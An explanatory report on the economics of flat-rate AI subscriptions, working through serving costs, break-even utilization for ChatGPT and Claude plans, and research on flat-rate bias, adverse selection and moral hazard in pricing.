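# Flat-Rate AI Subscriptions, Heavy Users and the Pressure to Make Money from Data

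## What is the worry about flat-rate AI subscriptions?

A flat-rate AI subscription lets a customer use a chatbot or coding assistant, up to some limit, for a fixed monthly fee. OpenAI sells ChatGPT this way, as Anthropic does with Claude and Google with Gemini. The provider uses computing power for every answer, and some subscribers ask for far more than others. The worry is that the heaviest users cost more than they pay, and that providers will recover the money in ways users did not sign up for: advertising, commercial use of what people type, or products that hold their attention for longer.

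### What an answer costs

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce an answer. Every question requires a new run, which occupies expensive chips. The model reads and writes text in tokens, small pieces that are often parts of words, and providers count and bill use in tokens. Developers who build products on a model pay a published price per token, called the API price (an API is the interface through which one program calls another). In spring 2026, AI Price Tracker, a site that collects such prices, listed Anthropic's mid-range model Sonnet at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and the larger Opus at $5 and $25.

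At those prices, a chat question that sends Sonnet 2,000 tokens and gets 500 back costs about 1.4 cents, so $20 would buy nearly 1,500 of them, or about 50 a day. An agent, an AI system that carries out a long task in many steps with little human input, costs much more to run. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) explains that an agent plans, calls a tool, reads the result, replans and repeats this dozens of times, reading more on each pass. Suppose a coding agent on Opus takes 50 steps, reading 60,000 tokens and writing 1,000 at each. Before any discount for text the model has recently processed, the job would cost $16.25, and two such jobs would cost more than a $20 monthly fee.

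The API price is not the provider's cost, though. Providers batch requests so that many customers share the cost of each read of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The real cost of a token therefore depends on how full the machines are. PitchBook adds that an outsider cannot tell whether a low price reflects better economics or a subsidy. Any estimate of the cost of serving a subscriber that starts from API prices is uncertain for the same reasons.

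A company that sells ordinary software, such as a word processor, loses nothing when one customer uses it far more than others do. Everhem's *The Anatomy of the Anthropic IPO* puts the gross margin of a standard business software company, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, at 75% to 85%, because another user costs almost nothing to supply. AI companies started with much lower margins. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (March 2026) reports that Anthropic's margin rose from −94% in 2024, which means costs of $1.94 for every dollar of revenue, to about +40% in 2025.

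### The ladder of plans

The three companies each offer plans at several price levels, and most levels cost about the same across companies. The ChatGPT prices below come from *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing*, an October 2026 page by the price tracker CostBench, and the Gemini prices come from Google's *Get more out of Gemini*. For Claude, EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* gives the prices of the two most expensive personal plans, and CostBench's *All Claude Plans & Pricing* gives the rest.

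| Rung | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Low-priced | Go, $8 | AI Plus, $4.99 | none |
| About $20 | Plus, $20 | AI Pro, $19.99 | Pro, $20 |
| $100 and up | Pro, $100, $200 or $500 | AI Ultra, $99.99 or $199.99 | Max, $100; Ultra, $200 |
| Business, per seat | $25 | from $14 or $30 | $25 or $125 |

Fritz AI's *ChatGPT Pricing in 2026* (2026) listed ads for American users in April on ChatGPT's two lowest tiers, the free plan and Go, and none on Plus.

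Subscribers who move to a more expensive plan are mostly paying for a higher usage limit, which caps use over some hours, a week or a month. Google measures use by the computing it takes, so a long chat or a complex prompt uses up more of the limit. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the subscriber reaches a weekly cap. AI Pro allows four times as much use as the free plan. The $199.99 plan allows twenty times as much as Pro for ten times the price, so Google's heaviest users get a volume discount. Anthropic gives Ultra subscribers ten times the weekly allowance of Pro, in line with the price. A "flat" price therefore covers use only up to a limit, which the provider can change.

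### The claim, step by step

The argument that flat prices lead to ads and data collection has four steps:

1. A flat price attracts heavy users, meaning subscribers whose use costs the provider more than the fee brings in.
2. Heavy users cause the provider to lose money.
3. The losses create pressure to find other income.
4. The provider gives way, through advertising, through use of conversations or through engagement optimization.

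Engagement optimization means designing or training a product to get people to use it more often or for longer. Data monetization means earning money from what users reveal, including in conversations, whether by targeting ads, training models or selling the information.

One can accept most of this argument and still reject its conclusion, because the companies could raise prices instead of turning to advertising. Axios described low-cost subscriptions as among the most heavily subsidized products the AI companies sell. It expected the subsidies to end once OpenAI and Anthropic went public, and AI to become more expensive as a result. May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, told Axios that the companies are "going to raise prices because they have to."

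### People who pay and people who do not

Heavy users and free-tier users get mixed up in discussions of this subject. In this report, a heavy user is someone who pays for a subscription and uses more than the fee covers. Someone on the free tier pays the provider nothing but may use the service very little, perhaps asking only three questions a week.

The second group is far larger. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying ones, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a December 2026 news brief in Chinese from DoNews, citing Bloomberg. That leaves about 1.1 billion people who pay nothing. If each cost OpenAI ten cents a month (an invented figure, to show the scale), OpenAI would spend $110 million a month on them. That equals the loss on 110,000 subscribers who each cost $1,000 a month more than their fee.

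The provider can also respond differently to each group. Heavy users have a payment card on file and evidently want more of the product, so the company can sell them a bigger plan, charge them for the excess or cut them off at a limit. Free users pay no fee that the company could raise, so it can instead hold down the cost of serving them, hope they upgrade, or earn something from their attention or data. Advertising also suits free users better because someone has to see the ads, and a coding agent that runs through the night uses a great many tokens with nobody watching.

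OpenAI treated free users and $200 subscribers differently in the late summer of 2026. In August it lifted the cap on the number of free text chats, according to the Chinese technology writer 数码速览 (2026) in *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗*. *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in September the company stopped selling new $200 subscriptions for nearly three weeks because of demand for a new model, then brought the plan back with about half the earlier allowance.

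Subscribers' fees may help to pay for the free tier through a cross-subsidy, in which some customers' payments cover the cost of serving others. If so, every dollar that a heavy user costs beyond the fee leaves a dollar less for free users and gives the provider a reason to look for advertisers. Go subscribers fall between the two groups, since they pay $8 and may still see ads. But if ads and data collection turn out to result from the cost of the free tier, a provider would have the same motive for both even without any heavy users.

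### Where the chain could break

A flat price can fill a plan with heavy users in two ways. People who already expect to use a lot sign up because a subscription is cheaper for them than paying by the token. Once subscribed, people also use more than they otherwise would, because extra answers add nothing to their bill. Evidence for this claim would be subscribers who use much more than similar customers on metered billing (charging by the amount used), or customers who move to a flat plan as their use grows. One hint comes from Ramp, a firm that tracks business expenses. Axios cited Ramp figures showing that 28% of companies' spending on OpenAI's chat products in February 2026 went through personal plans. That shows work moving onto consumer subscriptions, but not how much. The claim would look weak if heavy use barely fell when providers started to meter it.

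The obvious solutions are usage limits and metering, and providers have combined both with the flat fee. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* (2024) launched the plan with "unlimited access" to the company's smartest model. By late 2026, all three companies set limits and sold credits for some kinds of use beyond them. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects usage charges to replace the subscription altogether.

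A plan can make money even though its heavy users, by definition, cost more than they pay. Suppose ten subscribers each pay $20. If nine cost $5 each to serve and one costs $100, the provider takes in $200 and spends $145. Whether a plan makes money depends on utilization, the share of the maximum allowed use that a subscriber consumes, averaged over everybody on the plan. At the break-even utilization, the cost of serving the plan equals its price. The alarming numbers usually describe full use. TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000*, for example, reported an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for a subscriber who uses everything the plan allows. To work out whether the plan loses money, we also need to know how many subscribers come near that limit and what their tokens cost to produce. Low average use, or a serving cost far below the API price, would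 count against a loss.

The cost of a heavy user also depends on timing. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), wrote that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage and sometimes behind it. An extra job costs the provider little beyond electricity when machines are idle, but when they are full it displaces a job that another customer would have paid for.

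Providers can also close a loss by charging more or by computing more cheaply. OpenAI's halved allowance works like a price rise because $200 now buys less use, although the company says more efficient models make up for it. A $500 plan arrived at the same time (Constantin, 2026, *'A new renaissance of creativity'*). Competition limits how far providers can raise prices. Google cut its entry plan from $7.99 to $4.99 in June 2026, and OpenAI was weighing reductions of its own, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). On the computing side, Anthropic told US regulators in its filing for a stock market listing that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Anthropic's own saving may be larger or smaller, and the overall saving can vanish if people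 respond by running more tasks.

A company that loses money on some subscribers is under no particular pressure while investors are willing to fund its growth. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026. The claim that every provider burns cash is therefore out of date. In March, however, Axios published a projection that OpenAI would burn $14 billion over the year.

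Financial pressure can also come from sources other than heavy subscribers. Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, by Mowshowitz's count, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that its customers can leave at any time. If customers used too little, the company would struggle to pay for that computing. To support the claim that subscription losses create pressure, one would want accounts that separate those losses from the costs of research, free users and long contracts, or executives' statements that tie a search for new income to heavy subscribers in particular.

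The last step, from pressure to data monetization, is the hardest to establish, because a company may want advertising income whether or not it is losing money. In January 2026, Friar presented ads as a service to people close to a purchase and as support for a free tier "that drives broad adoption." A finance chief has good reason to describe ads favorably, but her explanation can be tested, because if it is right, ads should appear where the free users are. If heavy users were the cause, one might expect ads or looser data terms to reach the expensive plans, or to arrive soon after losses on those plans grew, and to recede once limits had contained the losses.

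Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI offers limited evidence about which group of users drives a company toward ads. Morningstar put businesses' share of Anthropic's revenue at roughly 80%, and Rijo found no mention of advertising in the company's filing. Anthropic sells $100 and $200 plans to the same sort of coder that OpenAI does, but it has far fewer users. A forecast in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* had 5.4% of American internet users using Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% using ChatGPT. The two firms also differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot settle the question.

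## How much use makes a subscription lose money?

The price of a subscription is public, and anyone willing to run a plan to its limit can measure how much use it allows. The provider's cost for that use is harder to find out. It varies with the kind of request and with how many other people are using the machines at the time.

### What drives the cost of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's weights out of memory and then do arithmetic with them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, built a cost model of this process for the research group Epoch AI. In its simplest version one chip serves a batch of b requests together, and each step takes as long as the slower of two jobs:

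time per step = the larger of (size of weights ÷ memory speed) and (b × arithmetic per token ÷ arithmetic speed)

Reading the model's weights from memory takes the same time for one request as for a hundred, so the cost per token falls as the batch grows, until the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. For example, an Nvidia H100 chip that rents for $2 an hour takes about 5 milliseconds to read the weights of a small model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each. If the chip serves one person, a million tokens take about 80 minutes and cost $2.70, compared with about one cent when there are 300 people in the batch.

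Real systems save less than this because a large model runs across many chips, which need more time to exchange results as the batch grows. A provider that wants to answer quickly therefore uses smaller batches and accepts a higher cost per token. SemiAnalysis lists smaller batches among the ways companies deliver tokens faster. Anthropic's fast mode for Opus 5 runs at about 2.5 times the normal speed for double the price, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

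Processing a question costs less than generating the answer. The model can process all the input tokens in parallel, which makes fuller use of the chips, but it has to finish each output token before it starts the next. Erdil estimated that input should cost about a third as much as output when conversations are short. Anthropic and OpenAI currently charge a fifth as much for input as for output on their leading models.

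Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the customer may never see it. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) points out that chips produce these reasoning tokens in the same way as visible ones. A 200-token answer that follows 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning therefore costs about as much to generate as a 5,200-token essay. Opus 5 has five reasoning levels, so the same question can cost the provider quite different amounts depending on the level used.

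In long conversations, the provider caches the model's intermediate results for earlier text so that it doesn't have to process that text again. On Opus 5, it charges $0.50 per million cached tokens, against $5 for fresh input. The 50-step coding job described earlier cost $16.25 without this discount. If 58,000 of the 60,000 tokens read at each step come from the cache, the job costs about $3.20.

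Using the cache still costs money. The chips have to reread the stored context for every new token, and because each conversation has its own context, a bigger batch does not spread the cost. Erdil calculated this cost for Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights. With 100,000 tokens of context, the chips read 36 gigabytes of cache per output token, which adds about $6 per million output tokens in memory time alone. DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its cache, reads about a sixth as much.

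### Why token counts measure cost badly

Aun and colleagues calculated that, with the same model, chip and context length, an output token generated for a lone request costs 22.5 times as much as one generated in a batch of 70. Under other assumptions about memory and numerical precision, the ratio ranged from about 10 to 48. They derived these ratios from the model's published design and the chip's memory speed, and tested the underlying cost model on three Nvidia workstation cards. The ratios will differ on a large provider's machines, but batching lowers the cost per token there too.

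They also proved that no meter can fix this if it prices each request separately. Suppose reading the weights costs W and reading one conversation's context costs K. If n identical requests run together, each round of tokens costs W + nK. If they run one after another, the same tokens cost n(W + K). A meter that ignores other customers' traffic must charge the same in both cases, so at least one bill is wrong.

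Billing by simple token count can greatly misstate how much chip time customers use. Aun and colleagues simulated five groups of customers sharing the same machines and divided each group's share of the bill by its share of chip time. With token billing, this ratio was 7.36 times as high for the most overcharged group as for the least. After they adjusted the bills for batch size, it was only 1.06 times as high.

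Cached text matters most for subscriptions because coding agents read so much of it. In the small model that Aun and colleagues used as their reference, a cached input token cost about 60% as much as a fresh one over a typical job, but providers commonly charge only 5% to 10% of the fresh-token price. They can recover the difference through output prices, but their margin may be thinner than expected from the price list when an agent reads a lot of cached text and writes little.

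### The break-even formula

For all these faults, tokens at API prices are the one measure of use that an outsider can apply to every plan, and a short formula turns them into a break-even point. Let P be the plan's monthly price and V the API price of everything the plan allows in a month. Let m be the gross margin on API sales, so that tokens which sell for $1 cost the provider 1 − m dollars to produce. A subscriber who uses a share u of the allowance then costs u × V × (1 − m). Setting that cost equal to P gives the break-even utilization:

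u = P / (V(1 − m))

In June 2026, SemiAnalysis measured V by buying every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic, running long coding tasks on each until it reached the weekly limit, and pricing the tokens at API rates. Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* describes the test. The earlier rule of thumb was that a $200 plan allowed at most around $2,000 of use. SemiAnalysis got about $8,000 from Claude's $200 plan and $14,000 from ChatGPT's.

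TechSpot also reported the firm's break-even points. Claude's $20 and $100 plans broke even at about 20% utilization and its $200 plan at 10%, while the figures for ChatGPT were 11.4% and 5.7%. The formula gives the same results with a margin of 75%. For Claude's $200 plan, for example, 200 / (8,000 × 0.25) is 10%. At that margin, the break-even points imply that full use of a $20 plan was worth about $400 on Claude and $700 on ChatGPT. The table repeats the calculation with a lower and a higher margin.

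| Plan | Full use at API prices | Break-even if m = 50% | If m = 75% | If m = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, $20 | $400 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| ChatGPT, $20 | $700 | 5.7% | 11.4% | 28.6% |
| Claude, $200 | $8,000 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| ChatGPT, $200 | $14,000 | 2.9% | 5.7% | 14.3% |

Someone who uses 15% of the allowance on the $200 Claude plan costs Anthropic more than the fee if the margin is 50% or 75%, and less if it is 90%. The margin in every column is assumed. Tom's Guide rightly warns that OpenAI does not lose $14,000 on a subscriber who uses their full allowance.

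The evidence on m is mixed. Erdil found that companies selling access to open models seemed to charge less than twice what the chips cost to rent, which means a margin below 50%. But many companies can sell the same open model, and that competition holds the price down, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic control who may sell theirs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of token prices since 2020, compares OpenAI's reasoning model o1, at $15 per million input tokens, with DeepSeek's R1, which arrived in early 2025 at $0.55, and attributes the gap to market power. If o1 cost no more to run than R1, and DeepSeek at least covered its costs, OpenAI's margin on input was above 95%. Both conditions are doubtful, so a margin of 75% is plausible, but so are much higher or lower margins.

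V can also change while the cost of serving a plan stays the same. Suppose a provider with a 75% margin halves its API prices and leaves its subscriptions alone. Full use of the $200 Claude plan would then be worth $4,000 instead of $8,000, and the margin would fall to 50%. A subscriber who used everything would still cost the provider $2,000, so the plan would still break even at 10% use. An analyst who kept m at 75% would wrongly put the break-even point at 20%. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that OpenAI lowered the dollar value of its plans in the fall by cutting the price of its GPT-6.1 Sol model without changing the token limits.

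SemiAnalysis tested the plans again in October by sending prompts that isolated one type of token at a time and measuring how far the provider's usage meter moved. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) reports that a plan has no single value, because the meter weights models and types of token differently from the API price list. Parekh gives some of the results. The $200 ChatGPT plan, whose allowance OpenAI had just halved for new subscribers, ran out after about $2,897 of GPT-6 Astra. The Claude plan allowed about $2,485 of Fable 5.1, which can use only half of that plan's allowance. At a 75% margin, OpenAI would break even on a subscriber who used only Astra and consumed 28% of the allowance, compared with 5.7% in June. With the two companies' everyday models, though, a Claude plan was worth about five times as much as a ChatGPT plan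 at the same price. The June percentages therefore apply only to that month's limits and to coding agents, not to other models or ordinary chat.

### A plan with 100 subscribers

A few heavy users can raise a plan's average utilization substantially. Suppose a $200-a-month plan costs the provider $2,000 when fully used, as Claude's would have in June at a 75% margin. Its 100 subscribers pay a total of $20,000 a month. Ninety use 4% of their allowance and ten use 60%.

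Each light user costs $80 to serve and leaves a surplus of $120. Each heavy user costs $1,200, which is $1,000 more than the fee. The provider needs more than eight light users to cover one heavy user, and here it has nine. If one of the light users sets up an agent that uses the whole allowance, that person's cost rises from $80 to $2,000, and the plan as a whole loses money.

| Subscribers | Average utilization | Average cost | Monthly result |
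|---|---|---|---|
| 90 at 4%, 10 at 60% | 9.6% | $192 | $800 profit |
| 89 at 4%, 10 at 60%, 1 at 100% | 10.6% | $211 | $1,120 loss |
| The same people, with use capped at 40% | 8.0% | $159 | $4,080 profit |

In all three cases the typical subscriber uses 4% and is profitable. Tom's Guide says providers are generous because most subscribers never come near the ceiling. A plan can still lose money when that is true, because average use depends as much on the amount the heaviest users consume as on how many of them there are.

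The cap restores the profit, but each of the eleven heavy users still costs $600 more than the fee. By this arithmetic, the provider would do better if all eleven canceled, making $10,680 a month from the 89 who stayed. But Megalaa and colleagues argue that subsidized plans can make sense as marketing, and they attribute part of a recent surge in the use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to the company's generosity. A heavy user who persuades an employer to buy API access could be worth far more than the $1,000 loss.

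### Why cheaper tokens may not help

Token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2025, according to Du, from $60 per million input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Prices halved about every 1.1 years among the cheapest models and about every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones, though the prices of individual models varied widely around both trends.

Du found no steady decline for flagship models, the ones people buy $200 plans to use. This is partly because the study counts a model as a flagship only if input costs more than $5 per million tokens, so a top model that becomes cheap enough drops out of the group. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was Anthropic's flagship, but at exactly $5 it would count as mid-priced. It cost a third as much per token as its predecessor and also generated fewer tokens, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*.

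A provider's bill depends on the cost per token and the number of tokens used, and agents have increased the number used. TechSpot reports that an agentic system can need up to 1,000 times as many tokens as a standard prompt. A subscriber can switch to agents in an afternoon, but the price per token would have to halve ten times to offset a thousandfold increase, which would take about eleven years at the fastest rate Du measured.

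The same thing happens on a smaller scale with each new model. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than the previous model, and the price of cached text fell from $1 to $0.40, as the software developer Simon Willison noted. The 50-step coding job would have cost $6.40 at the old prices and costs $3.96 at the new ones. If the subscriber responds by running two jobs instead of one, the total rises to $7.92. OpenAI's own costs can rise in the same way.

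Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same work. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* put the average cost of a task at $1.10 for Opus 5 and $0.26 for GPT-5.6 Sol, each on its low effort setting. A provider therefore can't tell from per-token prices alone what a typical job will cost. But cheaper tokens do help when the work stays the same. TechSpot reports SemiAnalysis's view that a model at the level of Opus 4.8 could eventually be profitable at around $20 a month. Subscribers would have to accept an older model and give it roughly as much work as they do now.

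### When the machines are full

So far, this section has counted only what the provider spends. When its machines are full, the provider also loses the sale that a subscriber's job displaces, which economists call an opportunity cost. Anthropic's Boris Cherny cited limited capacity in April 2026, when the company stopped letting subscribers run outside agents such as OpenClaw on their flat-rate plans. "Capacity is a resource we manage thoughtfully," he said, and he added that the plans "weren't built for the usage patterns" of such tools, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026).

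If developers are waiting to buy every available token at the API price, each dollar's worth that a subscriber uses costs the provider a dollar of sales. The break-even formula then loses its margin term and becomes P / V. On the June figures, a $200 Claude subscriber who used more than 2.5% of the allowance would bring in less than Anthropic could earn by selling the same tokens to developers. For ChatGPT, the threshold would be 1.4%. Neither company would record a loss at that level of use, but it would earn less than it could have, and only during the hours when its machines were full.

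The shortage seems to have been real, at least for Anthropic. In *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, SemiAnalysis expected a lack of computing to limit the company's growth. In October, Megalaa and colleagues estimated that subscriptions brought in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue and could take up more than 40% of its inference computing. On those rough numbers, the same amount of computing earned one sixth as much from subscribers as from other customers.

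### How much do subscribers use?

The formula requires each plan's average utilization, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published that figure or any breakdown of use across subscribers. Tom's Guide says the typical user stays well below the break-even point but gives no data. The available evidence consists of a few individual cases and one indirect estimate.

In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison says he uses coding agents heavily and pays each company $100 a month. He put his use at around $1,000 a month with each, at API prices. At a 75% margin, that use would cost each company about $250, or $150 more than his fee, while at 90% each would roughly break even. His Claude use is about half of what SemiAnalysis's figures imply the $100 plan allowed in June. Willison is unlikely to be typical, but his case shows that a person can reach this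 level of use through ordinary work.

Customers on metered billing show how much people use when no allowance stops them. Palazzolo's *Rising AI Costs Are Becoming a Problem For Even Investors* describes a venture capital firm that gave five of its staff metered Claude accounts and found that each cost more than $1,000 a day. At that rate, someone would reach the $8,000 ceiling of the June test in about a week. SemiAnalysis talked to more than 50 business customers and found monthly token budgets ranging from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars. Businesses may not spend their full budgets, and they differ from people who buy their own plans. Still, such a wide range among customers who pay for every token suggests that use of a flat-rate plan could be just as uneven.

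The design of the limits also affects utilization. A five-hour limit stops people from using a week's allowance in one sitting, so part of the allowance tends to expire. ChatGPT's Pro plans have no such limit, and Parekh notes that this makes it easier to use more of the allowance. Two plans with the same V can therefore have different average utilization.

Average utilization can be roughly calculated from the estimate of Anthropic's computing. If Anthropic earns one sixth as much per unit of computing from subscribers as from customers who pay API prices, then $200 in fees buys about $1,200 of use at API prices. That is 15% of the $8,000 ceiling, above the 10% at which the plan breaks even with a 75% margin. But the result depends heavily on the share of computing that subscribers use. If that share were 30% instead of 40%, average utilization would be just under 10%, and the plan would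 make a small profit.

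## Why charge one price when use varies so much?

OpenAI and Anthropic already count every token to bill developers and enforce usage limits. They could also charge each subscriber for the exact amount used, and then they wouldn't have to guess average use. One reason to sell a flat plan anyway is that buyers dislike metered billing, and many choose a flat fee even when it costs them more.

### People pay extra to avoid a meter

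In the 1970s the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, let households choose how to pay for local calls. A household might pay $7.50 a month for unlimited calls, or $5 for 50 calls and five cents for each additional call. The metered plan was cheaper for anyone who made fewer than 100 calls a month. But Fishburn, Odlyzko and Siders report in *Fixed fee versus unit pricing for information goods* that in the company's trials, more than half of the customers who made fewer than 50 calls usually took the flat rate, which at those prices cost them 50% more than the metered plan.

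Offering a flat rate also limits how much a seller can earn by charging for use. Train, McFadden and Ben-Akiva (1987), in *The Demand for Local Telephone Service*, built a statistical model of households' plan choices and calls. They found that raising the charge for calls had a negligible effect on the phone company's revenue, because enough households already had flat-rate service or moved to it when calls became more expensive. But demand for each plan, including the flat-rate ones, fell sharply when its monthly fee rose.

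Lambrecht and Skiera (2006), in *Paying too much and being happy about it*, studied the same choice with three data sets, one covering more than six million internet connections. They use the term "flat-rate bias" for choosing a flat rate when paying by use would be cheaper. Some customers made the opposite mistake and paid by use when a flat rate would have saved them money. Customers who picked too small a plan were significantly more likely to leave the company, but those who overpaid for a flat rate were not.

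This bias can cost people a lot. DellaVigna and Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, obtained attendance and payment records for 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Members who paid the full monthly fee of over $70 came about four times a month in their first six months. They paid an average of $17.27 per visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 per visit. Paying per visit would have saved money for 80% of them. Over a whole membership, the average loss was $614 out of $1,423 spent.

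DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is overconfidence. In a separate survey, gym users expected to go 9.5 times in the next month, while the members in their records went 4.17 times. Fishburn and colleagues give two more reasons from the telephone research. A flat rate insures people against a sudden large bill, and it saves them from wondering whether each call is worth the money.

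Some research suggests that customers choose better than this. Miravete analyzed a 1986 telephone pricing experiment in Kentucky and found that households learned from their bills and switched plans to save even very small amounts. The same data ruled out fear of risk as the reason people preferred flat rates, which counts against the insurance explanation. The gym results may also partly reflect the effort of exercise, which people easily put off, whereas asking a chatbot a question takes almost no effort.

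A casual AI subscriber can overpay a lot. Someone who asks ten short questions a day pays $20 a month for a plan but uses only about $4 worth at Sonnet's API prices. The comparison is a little unfair because the $20 also buys an app, extra features and room for busier months. It also assumes people would use the API, but few outside software development would open an account, and for most of them the cheaper alternative is the free tier.

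### When a flat fee earns more than a meter

A seller with no competitors would normally prefer to charge by use, because people who use a product more tend to value it more, and metering brings in more money from them. But metering also costs money, since the seller has to record use, send itemized bills and settle disputes. *Nonlinear Pricing of Information Goods* (Sundararajan, 2004) showed that any such cost makes it profitable to offer a flat fee alongside metered pricing, if extra use costs the seller nothing and even unlimited use has only a finite value to each customer.

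To prove this, suppose the heaviest user pays $100 under metered pricing and metering that customer costs $3, so the seller keeps $97. The seller then adds an unlimited plan for $98. The heaviest user switches because the plan costs $2 less and allows more use, and the seller keeps the full $98 because it doesn't have to meter the plan. Other customers may switch too. Under the best metered prices, the seller kept at most $97 from any of them, so it gains from each one who switches. Everyone else stays on metered pricing and pays the same as before.

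The seller's gain on the heaviest user is only $1, and it disappears if that customer's extra use costs more than $1 to serve. With a cost of use added, a flat fee earns more from an existing customer when

(F − R) + M > E

Here F is the flat fee, R is what the customer would pay under metered pricing, M is the cost of metering and E is the cost of serving the extra use that the flat fee encourages. Flat-rate bias raises F − R, the premium people will pay to avoid metered pricing. Sundararajan's result covers the case where E is zero.

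M is probably small for an AI company, which counts tokens anyway, so the premium has to cover most of E. Suppose a customer would pay $15 on a meter but accepts a $20 plan, and metering costs $1. The provider earns more from the flat plan as long as the extra use costs it less than $6. If the API margin is 75%, $6 covers tokens that would sell for $24 through the API. That is enough for the customer to more than double their chat use, or to run at most seven of the 50-step coding jobs described earlier, at $3.20 each with caching.

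A flat fee can earn more than charging by use, even when metering costs nothing, depending on how customers differ. Fishburn and colleagues considered a seller with no competitors and no cost of serving extra use. In one case, the total amount people would pay did not depend on how much they wanted to use. If that amount ranges evenly from nothing to $40 a month, the best flat fee is $20, half of the people buy, and the seller earns $10 per potential customer. The best single price per unit earns only $7.50, because it deters heavy users who don't value the service any more than light users do. When the researchers instead spread customers evenly by total value and by value per unit, charging per unit earned 47% more than the flat fee.

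Fishburn and colleagues thought the first pattern more natural for information goods such as news and films. It seems plausible for chatbots too, since one good answer about a lease may be worth more than a hundred idle questions. It fits coding agents less well, because a developer who gives an agent ten useful jobs probably gets closer to ten times the value of one, and can pay accordingly. Fishburn and colleagues also observed that businesses accept usage-based charges more readily than consumers do.

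### Who joins, and how much more they use

Even in Sundararajan's model, heavier users choose the flat fee and lighter users pay by use. This does no harm when extra use costs the seller nothing. When it does cost the seller money, economists call this sorting adverse selection, because the people most attracted to a flat plan cost the most to serve.

Adverse selection can get worse over time. In the earlier example of a $200 plan with ninety light users and ten heavy ones, the provider's small profit would turn into a loss if seven light users moved to a cheaper plan. Raising the price would give the remaining light users more reason to leave, while the heavy users would still be getting a bargain. Flat-rate bias slows this down because it keeps many light users on a plan that doesn't suit them. If AI subscribers learn from experience, as Miravete's telephone customers did, that bias will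 protect the provider less.

The other problem is that a flat fee encourages extra use, which economists call moral hazard. Aviv Nevo, John Turner and Jonathan Williams measured this in 2016 with hourly records of roughly 55,000 broadband subscribers. Microeconomic Insights' *Demand for residential broadband* explains that the new plans in the study charged a monthly fee for a data allowance and then a price for each gigabyte beyond it. Subscribers who had nearly used up their allowance by the last day of the month might have to pay for more data that day, but they got a fresh allowance the next morning. They used about 20% less on the last day than on the first day of the new month. Those with plenty of allowance left used about 10% more on the last day, when the leftover data was about to expire.

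Nevo and colleagues then used these responses to estimate demand at other prices. With no charge for use and an average connection speed, the average subscriber would use about 66 gigabytes a month, up 38% from 48 under the existing plans. Subscribers would pay an average of only $0.36 a month for one more gigabyte of allowance. *Usage-Based Pricing of Residential Broadband*, by Malone, Turner and Williams, draws on more than 75,000 subscribers and finds that charging by use limited growth among the most extreme users, so at least some very heavy use responds to price.

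The size of the response differs between services. Train and colleagues found that households changed their calling only slightly when they changed plans. Ascarza, Lambrecht and Vilcassim cite research in which people see more benefit in a product when it is free, and argue that this raises use by more than the price cut alone would.

The $40 example can show how much extra use a flat fee can support. Suppose now that use costs the seller money. When use is metered, the monthly cost of serving each person is spread evenly from $0 to $10, with an average of $5. The table gives the profit per potential customer at the seller's most profitable price in each case.

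| Use on the flat plan, compared with the meter | Profit from flat fee | Profit from meter |
|---|---|---|
| The same | $7.66 | $5.21 |
| Twice as much | $5.63 | $5.21 |
| Three times as much | $3.91 | $5.21 |

The flat fee still comes out ahead when the service has a real cost, and even when use doubles, but not when use triples. A rise of 38%, as in the broadband estimate, would leave it well ahead. The example favors flat pricing because it leaves out adverse selection. Heavy users here value the service no more than light users do, so they are no more likely to buy.

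### What agents change

A person who types questions and reads the answers can use only so much. Someone who sent a chatbot one short question every minute, eight hours a day, for 22 days a month would send 10,560 questions. At Sonnet's API prices, these would cost about $143. With a 75% margin, the provider would spend about $36 on them, which is more than a $20 subscription brings in but far less than a $200 one does. Hardly anybody could keep this up, so the length of the working day largely limited ordinary chat use and reduced the need for a usage limit.

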